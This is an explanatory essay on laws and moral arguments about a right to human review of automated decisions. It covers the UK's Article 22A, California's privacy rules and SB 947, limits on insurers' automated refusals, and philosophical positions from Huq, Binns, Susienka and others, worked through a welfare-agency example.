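The UK has lifted its general prohibition on significant decisions made by software alone, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. A company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make other significant decisions this way, but it must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

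The new law is more explicit than the old one about token review. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Parliament didn't define "meaningful", but it did require consideration of how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A minister can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement do or don't count, so a future government could make the test easier or harder to meet without a new act.

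Most of the detail comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its older guidance on AI says reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They must also weigh up the recommendation and consider other relevant factors, rather than apply it routinely. By this standard, the manager in the ICO's case study who clicks through the red candidates isn't meaningfully involved in rejecting them.

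An employer that wrongly believes a manager is making its decisions has no reason to tell rejected applicants that they can ask for a human. The ICO suspected that many of the employers it spoke to had made this mistake, so the applicants who most need this right may be less likely than others to hear about it.

### California's privacy rules and the law on firing

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so most protection comes from the states. California has gone furthest with broad rules. In 2025, its privacy agency approved regulations for automated decisions about jobs, pay, loans, housing, education and healthcare. Businesses that already use such systems have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

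The regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them only if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise, the business must tell people before it uses the technology and explain the result if they ask. It must also let them opt out, with several exceptions.

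One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Another is for hiring and admissions. There, a business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only to assess how well a person would perform, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Most employers would say that their hiring software meets these conditions, so a Californian applicant may have a right to learn that software rejected her but no right to have a human make or review the decision.

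California's legislators tried to go further in employment with the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required human review of automated firings and disciplinary decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The bill would also have required notice for a much longer list of decisions, including hiring, pay, promotion, schedules and access to training (Karasik, 2025, *Robo Boss Rejection*). Newsom called the bill "overly broad" and objected that businesses would have had to give notice about even harmless tools. He also thought the privacy regulations would deal with part of the problem.

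A narrower version, SB 947, became law on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* and TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, though another National Law Review summary gives January 1. The act requires a human only for discipline and dismissal. Employers may not rely solely on software for these decisions, and if they rely on it "primarily", a human must corroborate the output. If the human can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The act also bans some other uses of such software, including inferring whether an employee belongs to a legally protected group, or predicting that an employee will exercise a legal right and acting against them for it.

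The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A manager checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the output to discipline her. If the output had been right, the employer could have disciplined her but would have had to tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a human corroborated the result, and whom she could contact. She could also have asked for a description of the data about her that the system used.

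Under the act, the human may use either the information underlying the output or other supporting material, according to the National Law Review. A manager could therefore review the same timecards as the software, which might catch a miscalculation but not missing information, such as the protected leave. Some coverage makes the act sound stricter than it is. TechRadar writes that managers must provide their own evidence, and PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* says they need other evidence, such as performance reviews.

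Much will also depend on the word "primarily". An employer could claim that a supervisor was already unhappy with the employee and that the software's warning was only one consideration, and then nobody would have to corroborate the warning. The act is still harder to satisfy with a click than a rule that only gives someone the power to object, because the employer can't use the output if the reviewer does nothing.

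### Doctors and insurance claims

Several American states require human involvement when insurers refuse to pay for medical treatment. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse treatment on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. In 2025, Texas banned insurers from using automated systems, wholly or partly, to make such refusals. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent judgment.

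These laws restrict automated refusals but let insurers approve claims by software alone. This makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment is worse than wrongly paying for it. SB 947 similarly favours the employee, because a manager must confirm a warning from the software but not a clean record.

State laws have limited reach, however. Many large American employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance, and federal law generally prevents states from regulating these plans as insurance. An employee of such a company might not be protected by her state's law, even if an insurer processes her claim.

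Other restrictions are on the way. PYMNTS reports that another California bill, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgment of a licensed professional. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that a few other states are working on laws similar to SB 947.

### What the human has to do

The main definitions are similar, although lawmakers and regulators wrote them for different purposes. The British column in this table combines the new law with the ICO's older guidance, and the GDPR column draws on the European guidelines.

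| | GDPR | EU AI Act | UK | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Can override the output or stop the system | Can go against the recommendation | Can make or change the decision |
| Competence | Required | Required, with training | Required | Must know how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | All relevant data | The system's abilities and limits | The available data and other relevant factors | The output and any other relevant information |
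| Time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Stage | Before the decision takes effect | While the system is in use, but not necessarily in each case | Before the decision takes effect | Before the decision takes effect |

Authority is the easiest condition to meet on paper, since an employer can write it into a job description. But Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had authority in practice. An employer in the same position might point to cases in which managers had overruled the software, though this wouldn't show that the managers were right to do so.

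The most obvious omission is a minimum review time, because token review so often results from workload. A fixed minimum would be hard to set, since a reviewer may need ten seconds to notice a missing licence and an hour to understand a disputed dismissal. But the time spent can still be evidence. If the insurer's manager got through all 480 rejections in one afternoon, the insurer could hardly claim that he had weighed all the relevant data on every applicant.

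None of the definitions requires the reviewer to make better decisions than the software. A manager who reads every file carefully and overturns twice as many correct rejections as wrong ones would satisfy the European guidelines. The AI Act comes closest to addressing this, because it also requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate. That requirement doesn't cover the person checking the system.

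### What would happen to the 480 applicants?

Suppose the insurer's software rejects 480 applicants and a manager considers the other 20. Under the GDPR, the insurer has made 480 automated decisions and needs an exception for them. The manager's involvement doesn't change this, because he considered only the 20 people on the shortlist. If the contract exception applied, each of the 480 could ask for a human to reconsider their application.

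If 80 of the applicants had failed a yes-or-no question about their right to work, the ICO wouldn't expect a human to take part in those rejections. Article 22 has no explicit exception for simple rules, so an employer in the EU has less certainty. Few of those applicants would gain much from an appeal, though, unless they had ticked the wrong box.

In the EU, from December 2027, the AI Act will also require the insurer to tell applicants that it uses the system, put trained people in charge of the system, and explain its decisions to those who qualify under Article 86. The Act won't require the insurer to open any of the 480 applications.

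In the UK, the insurer can use software to reject all 480 applications if it avoids sensitive data and provides the safeguards. If 5% of those rejected asked for a human decision, the manager would read 24 more applications. If everyone did, he would read all 480, and the software would have saved him no time. An employer therefore has a reason not to make the appeal too prominent.

In California, the insurer could probably use the hiring exception, and SB 947 doesn't require a human to review rejected applications. The person who got the job would have more protection, because if the insurer later relied primarily on a software recommendation to fire her, a manager would have to corroborate it first.

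The insurer could avoid most of these rules by having a manager properly consider all 500 applications with the score in front of him. Americans also rated this kind of arrangement as the fairest. The review would take him at least the 42 hours the software was supposed to save.

### Which public demands do these laws meet?

About half of Americans want AI to have no part in decisions on hiring, loans or parole, but none of the general laws described here excludes it entirely. Even under the GDPR, a manager may use an algorithm's score as long as the manager makes a real decision. Texas's ban on automated refusals of treatment comes closer to what these Americans want, but it covers only one kind of decision.

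The law better serves people who would accept AI's help if a human decides, since Article 22 gives them roughly what they want, at least for decisions outside its exceptions. The British rules partly provide the legal right to a real person that most Americans in the Johns Hopkins poll wanted, but they are less suitable for people who want a human to make the original decision.

Lawmakers have done more to give people explanations than to let them state their case. The right to an explanation under the AI Act fits the German finding that people rate automated decisions as much fairer when they receive a specific reason. But Article 22 and the British law let people give their side only after an automated decision, when the job may already be filled. Participants in the study of self-service kiosks wanted to explain their circumstances beforehand as well, and no general rule described here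 gives job applicants that chance.

### Enforcement

Regulators have fined companies for breaking these rules, although the known cases are weak evidence of how often companies break them. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had not protected its riders' rights to human intervention and to contest decisions made by algorithms. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically rejected credit card applications and failed to explain the decisions properly to customers who asked.

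The trade union researchers chose four workplace cases that had led to official enforcement or successful claims, so we can't tell from their study how many other workers complained and lost, or never complained. The Uber drivers also had advantages that a job applicant usually lacks. They knew they had lost their accounts for suspected fraud, they could join with other drivers in the same position, and they had used their right of access to obtain evidence. A rejected applicant has probably never met any of the other 479, and may prefer to spend the time applying elsewhere.

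For this reason, a right that depends on individual complaints is likely to be less effective in hiring than in dismissals. Regulators can investigate without waiting for a complaint, but the ICO did not audit the employers in its recent work on recruitment. ITPro reports that California's labor commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors will be able to enforce SB 947. They can't bring a case under it until July 2027.

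## Is there a moral right to a human decision?

A moral right to a human decision would exist whether or not any law recognised it. Such a right is hardest to defend when humans make worse decisions than the algorithm.

Suppose a welfare agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a year, and 8,000 of the claimants are entitled to the money. Caseworkers talk to every claimant and wrongly refuse 800 eligible ones. An algorithm would wrongly refuse only 400, without approving any more people who don't qualify. But it would use only forms and official records, and no one would talk to the claimants.

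If claimants have a moral right to a human decision, an agency owes them one even when an algorithm makes fewer mistakes. The right could have limits, but if any more accurate algorithm could override it, it would be little more than a rule of thumb for choosing the more accurate method.

Supporters of the right want different things. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI in favour of a human, and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions. The agency could respect a right to contest and still let the algorithm settle most claims, but it couldn't use the algorithm if claimants had a right to keep machines out of these decisions.

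In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) makes a similar point to the ICO's about timing. For the right to mean anything, a human must exercise judgment after the machine has assessed the particular person, not only during the software's design.

### Treating each case on its merits

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human judgment as the only way to provide what he calls individual justice. The argument runs roughly as follows:

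1. Individual justice means assessing a case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them.
2. An algorithm applies generalisations that its designers or its training data fixed before the case arose.
3. A human can consider the case itself, including features that no generalisation anticipated.
4. Therefore only human judgment can provide individual justice.

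Imagine a claimant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital abroad. The agency's software accepts hospital stays as an excuse but has only domestic records. A caseworker would see at once that a foreign hospital stay is just as good an excuse. The agency could add foreign hospitals to the software, but sooner or later someone would have a good excuse that nobody had thought of.

Geddes (2022) makes a similar argument about courts in *The Death of the Legal Subject*. Predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in populations, while the law has traditionally tried to evaluate the individual closely.

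But humans generalise too. A caseworker who believes a claimant's story is relying on her experience of how honest people talk. If individual justice rules out all generalisation, caseworkers can't provide it either. But if it only requires attention to every relevant fact about the claimant, software might provide it one day. Huq points out that a machine can use evidence about the individual and a human can rely on statistics.

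Still, the two kinds of evidence differ, as Huq illustrates with a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. Both may be right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. Similarly, an agency that refuses a claimant because most people with her profile hide income would have refused her whether or not she hid any.

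Huq accepts that this difference can matter when the state blames someone for a past act, because people have less reason to behave well if the state would punish them either way. He doesn't think it matters for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and says that governments mostly use machine learning for those. But whether someone qualifies for a benefit is largely a question about facts, so his concession may cover more of the welfare system than he suggests. Even then, it supports a right to a decision based on individual evidence, such as the claimant's own payslips, rather than a right to a human decision, since software can read payslips too.

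Binns's argument is more convincing where the rules require judgment. If a benefit depends only on age and income, a caseworker may have nothing further to notice. But if it depends on whether someone had a good reason to leave her last job, nobody can list all the good reasons in advance.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their argument on equality between citizens:

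1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn.
2. A human judge or juror could one day be a defendant, but a machine could not.
3. Therefore machines should not replace human judges and jurors, however accurate the machines become.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who knows that she could be on trial herself judges the defendant as an equal, and her verdict is part of how citizens govern themselves. The two suggest that the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

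Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is valuable for what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things without it. For example, a human judge could be kept from needless cruelty by the thought that she might be a defendant one day. Software has no desire to be cruel, so it may not need that restraint.

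This reply works only if role-reversibility is purely a means to something else. Many people would want to keep their vote even if a committee of experts could choose better governments, and they might feel the same about being judged by an equal. But human judges can't always realistically expect to be judged themselves. A senior official with a secure pension is unlikely ever to claim unemployment benefit, even if nothing in principle prevents it.

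A later defence, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that a judge who could be in the defendant's place is more capable of mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy can't support a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. But a defendant could have a right to face someone capable of mercy without having a right to receive it, just as a job applicant may be entitled to fair consideration without being entitled to the job.

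### Dignity

The idea that automated decisions offend human dignity has a long history in European law. Meg Leta Jones traced it in a 2017 article, *The right to a human in the loop*, which contrasts European data protection law with an American tradition that values automation as fair and objective. One could argue from this contrast that people are owed a human in the loop because they have a dignity that others must respect, and a decision by a machine treats them as mere data. But the history shows only that lawmakers have disagreed about whether machine decisions treat people this way, not which tradition is right.

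Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, asks whether such a right could join the recognised international human rights. He compares the justifications for it with those that supporters of earlier new rights gave. If they follow the same pattern, the right is a plausible candidate for recognition. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany describes growing international acceptance of the right, although its content is still unsettled.

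Acceptance by governments doesn't settle the moral question, and Shany doesn't claim that it does. In his abstract, he says he is describing how people have justified new rights, not proposing how they should. Governments can also endorse a right without much thought. The African Union, China, the EU and the United States have all endorsed some form of this one, according to *The right to human decision*, but the proposals have received little public attention.

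A recent moral argument from dignity comes from Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*:

1. When a decision affects someone's most basic interests, especially life and liberty, respect for her dignity requires that whoever decides appreciates what is at stake for her and takes responsibility for the decision.
2. Only a moral agent can do this.
3. Therefore it is an injustice to leave such a decision to a machine, even if human experts agree that the machine decided correctly.

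Susienka draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. In Susienka's examples, a defendant sentenced to life in prison and a patient denied cover for a life-saving treatment both deserve to have the decision made, and the news delivered, by someone who understands what it means for a human life. Having someone to blame if the decision turns out to be wrong is not enough.

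Two of Huq's objections apply to Susienka's argument, though he wrote six years earlier. One is that "dignity" is too vague to be very useful. He cites a 2011 survey that found five meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. Susienka largely avoids this problem by specifying the kind of respect involved.

The other objection is harder to answer. Huq doubts that humans treat people with more respect than machines do, especially in welfare offices and criminal courts that process cases in bulk. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry or takes a dislike to her, and she might find it less humiliating to fill in a form.

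Susienka could reply that a contemptuous caseworker also wrongs the claimant, since the argument is that a human is necessary, not that any human will do. In practice, though, a right to a human who bears the moral weight of a decision could easily become a right to a human signature, because an agency can order its staff to sign letters but not to appreciate what a refusal means to someone.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, defend a less demanding duty to give people a certain kind of consideration, which decision-makers can violate by using a system whose workings nobody understands. An agency might be able to meet this objection by replacing the opaque system with a simpler algorithm rather than a caseworker. Even a general right to an explanation is controversial. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that it is often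 unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

### Huq's case against a general right

Huq tests the right by looking for something that could justify it:

1. A general right to a human decision would need support from accuracy, from people's interest in taking part and giving their reasons, from a duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, or from wider effects on society.
2. None of these supports human decisions across the board.
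3. Therefore there is no general right to a human decision.

His argument about accuracy relies on the kind of evidence that Meehl began to collect. He also observes that officials often don't give reasons, and that designers build reasons into an algorithm when they choose its goal and its data. He accepts that human involvement can benefit society. For example, requiring a human to approve every drone strike may keep a government from using drones too freely. But he regards this as a reason to design institutions carefully, not as evidence that individuals are owed a human decision.

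His most interesting argument is about being heard, and it concerns Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil told in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Taylor was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. It seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should be able to reach such a person.

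Huq argues that, besides the Catherine Taylors, people he calls Elizabeth Taylors would use that right. The machine had correctly refused them, but they could tell a convincing story. A reviewer can't always tell the two groups apart. Wealthier and better-educated people are also more likely to appeal, whether or not they have a good case. If the budget is fixed, money that goes to an Elizabeth Taylor isn't available for someone in need.

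He adds that a hearing is pointless if the law makes eligibility depend on a few fixed facts and the claimant wants to talk about something else. If the machine keeps missing a relevant fact, he would rather the agency fix the machine than correct refusals one at a time.

But fixing the machine may take years, and the agency might not learn of the fault unless people like Taylor can complain. Huq concedes that individual reviews could help diagnose faults. He also admits in a footnote that he can't fully answer the claim that a government is legitimate only if people can take part in decisions about them, because he doesn't offer a theory of legitimacy.

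Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of the right to a human. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He leaves open exactly what the machine would have to do about privacy, equality and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) endorses the general idea but stresses that Huq doesn't want governments to replace people with machines immediately or indiscriminately. Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which rules out much of what courts do.

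The proposal would do little for Taylor, because Huq says the most relevant question is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made an error in her case. If an auditor found the system excellent overall, her right would have been respected, but she would still have no housing assistance. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to system-wide rules. That would give her a remedy without requiring a human in every case.

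### Human bias, delay and cost

Some people go further than Huq and argue that justice requires using the algorithm. They reason that similar cases deserve similar treatment, and that human officials treat them differently while an algorithm gives the same answer to the same facts. On this view, a claimant whose caseworker is prejudiced or in a bad mood suffers a wrong that the algorithm would have prevented.

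Huq's best evidence for this comes from American courts. Until 2005, federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and almost doubled in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply that the argument from human flaws oversimplifies both human and machine decisions. Judging people involves emotional and moral considerations, so an algorithm without human failings may still leave out something important. Consistency is also of limited value if the answer is wrong, because a prejudiced algorithm harms everyone in the group it disfavours, not just the claimants assigned to one prejudiced caseworker.

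Delay and cost raise a different question of fairness, because other applicants bear them. If a caseworker spends an hour with each of the 10,000 claimants, the interviews alone are a year's work for about six people. If the agency can afford only four, a backlog builds, and a claimant who is behind on her rent may need a quick answer more than a conversation. Huq quotes the American judge Henry Friendly, who argued that at some point the benefit of another safeguard no longer justifies its cost.

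Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it odd that lawmakers insist more strongly on a human decision-maker as the stakes rise, despite evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and transport. If humans make more mistakes than the automated system, the law requires them where their mistakes do the most harm.

Still, most rights cost money. Criminal trials are slow and expensive, yet few people conclude that defendants have no right to one. The cost argument shows that a right to a human decision must have limits, and that its supporters have to say who should wait longer or receive less because of it. Langford (2020), writing about automation in social security and the courts, reasonably asks critics to look at the evidence and weigh the machine's failures against human ones.

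### The claimant nobody hears

If the agency switches to the algorithm, it will wrongly refuse 400 people instead of 800. Suppose caseworkers would also have wrongly refused 300 of those 400. Then 500 people gain from the switch and 100 lose, because a caseworker would have listened to them and paid them. The 500 will probably never know that they gained, but each of the 100 can say that she is entitled to the money and that nobody let her explain.

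Huq would have to favour the algorithm if the agency tests it and the eligibility rules don't call for moral judgment. He would tell the 100 that caseworkers wronged more people. He would also want to know who the 400 were, since he sees a serious problem when errors fall mainly on an already disadvantaged group. Lobel's argument also supports choosing the algorithm.

Binns would have to say that the algorithm denies individual justice to all 10,000 claimants, including those it pays. But individual justice is only one kind of justice, so he could still accept the algorithm because it spares 400 people a wrongful refusal, as long as he acknowledged the loss of individual justice. He couldn't say that a more accurate algorithm would make up for that loss.

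Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want to reserve some areas for human judgment, even if machines become better by every measure of results. If welfare is one of those areas, accuracy can't justify the switch to an algorithm, and they would have to accept 400 more wrongful refusals a year. If their argument applies only to something like criminal trials, they have no objection to the algorithm. The appeal to mercy doesn't help much here, since a caseworker usually has no power to pay someone who doesn't qualify.

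Susienka's answer depends on what a refusal would do to the claimant. If the claimant would lose her home or go without medicine, a person should make the decision and tell her about it, even though a person is more likely than an algorithm to be wrong. If she would only be refused a travel discount, probably no one needs to take moral responsibility for the decision.

Jones's history doesn't commit her to either side, though it implies that a European agency would have more trouble defending the switch than an American one. Shany could conclude that the claimants have a growing claim to a human decision under international law, but his method doesn't determine whether that claim should outweigh 400 wrongful refusals.

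The agency could let the algorithm approve claims and, before any refusal takes effect, offer the claimant an interview. At most 2,400 people would need one, which would take less than a quarter of the time needed to interview everyone. If the interviews prevented the refusal of the 100 people a caseworker would have paid, wrongful refusals would fall to 300. Caseworkers would probably also pay some Elizabeth Taylors. Even so, this arrangement provides most of what Binns, Susienka, and Kaminski and Urban want, and Huq's objections to it are about costs and errors that the agency could measure in a trial.

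AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool planned in Nevada that reads the transcripts of hearings on unemployment benefits and recommends a ruling. A human referee reviews each recommendation and signs it if he agrees. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Claimants would get a hearing, but the referee would have little time to think about what they said. The plan could satisfy someone who believes only that claimants should be able to speak, but not Binns and Susienka, unless the referee did much more than sign.

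### Does a public preference bind a government?

Suppose most voters want the agency to keep its caseworkers. Whether this gives the agency a reason to keep them depends partly on why the voters want it to.

People who prefer a human decision-maker may believe, wrongly, that caseworkers make fewer mistakes. In a similar real case that Huq mentions, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018. Under pressure from the community, it let people choose where to dig instead, and they found far fewer bad pipes. Residents presumably wanted safe water more than they wanted humans to pick the digging sites, so the city followed their stated preference but gave them less of what they cared about.

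When a preference rests on a mistake about accuracy, officials should first try to correct the mistake, for instance by publishing the results of a trial. If voters remain unconvinced, an elected government may have the authority to give them what they ask for, because people are entitled to make some bad decisions together. But in the welfare case, most voters will never claim the benefit, and they can't waive the interests of the 400 extra claimants who would be wrongly refused.

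A preference based on a view about respect is different, because people's attitudes help determine what counts as disrespectful. Firing someone by text message gives her the same information as telling her in person, but most people consider it an insult, and an employer who knows this and does it anyway insults her. If most people feel the same about a refusal from software, the agency has a reason to avoid it, however accurate the software is. Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, connects people's strong preference for human decision-makers with dignity in this way. Huq suspects that the preference may be little more than aesthetic, but this underrates how much manners matter to someone asking for help.

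Attitudes to automated decisions can also change. Huq expects that what seems dehumanising now may seem sensible to our children, and The Regulatory Review suggests that people may one day call for decisions by AI. If that happened, the agency would lose its reason to keep its caseworkers. Under Susienka's argument, which doesn't depend on public attitudes, the claimants would still be owed a human decision even if nobody asked for one any more.

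If the agency owes respect to the claimant, her own view should also count for more than the average voter's. The agency could tell her that caseworkers wrongly refuse 10% of the people who qualify and the algorithm 5%, and let her choose. A claimant who is tired of being questioned by officials might prefer the algorithm. One who chose the caseworker would accept a higher risk for herself, but she would also take up the caseworker's time, which other claimants could use.

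The experiments had mixed results on how much people's preference for a human depends on beliefs about accuracy. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether people would still want a human caseworker who wrongly refused twice as many claimants as the algorithm. Those who said yes would at least not be basing their preference on a mistaken belief about accuracy.

They could still be mistaken about what the caseworker does. Someone who wants a human to decide out of respect for the claimant probably imagines a person who listens and thinks first. That preference is a reason for the agency to pay for enough staff to work this way, but it doesn't justify having a referee read and sign a recommendation in five minutes.
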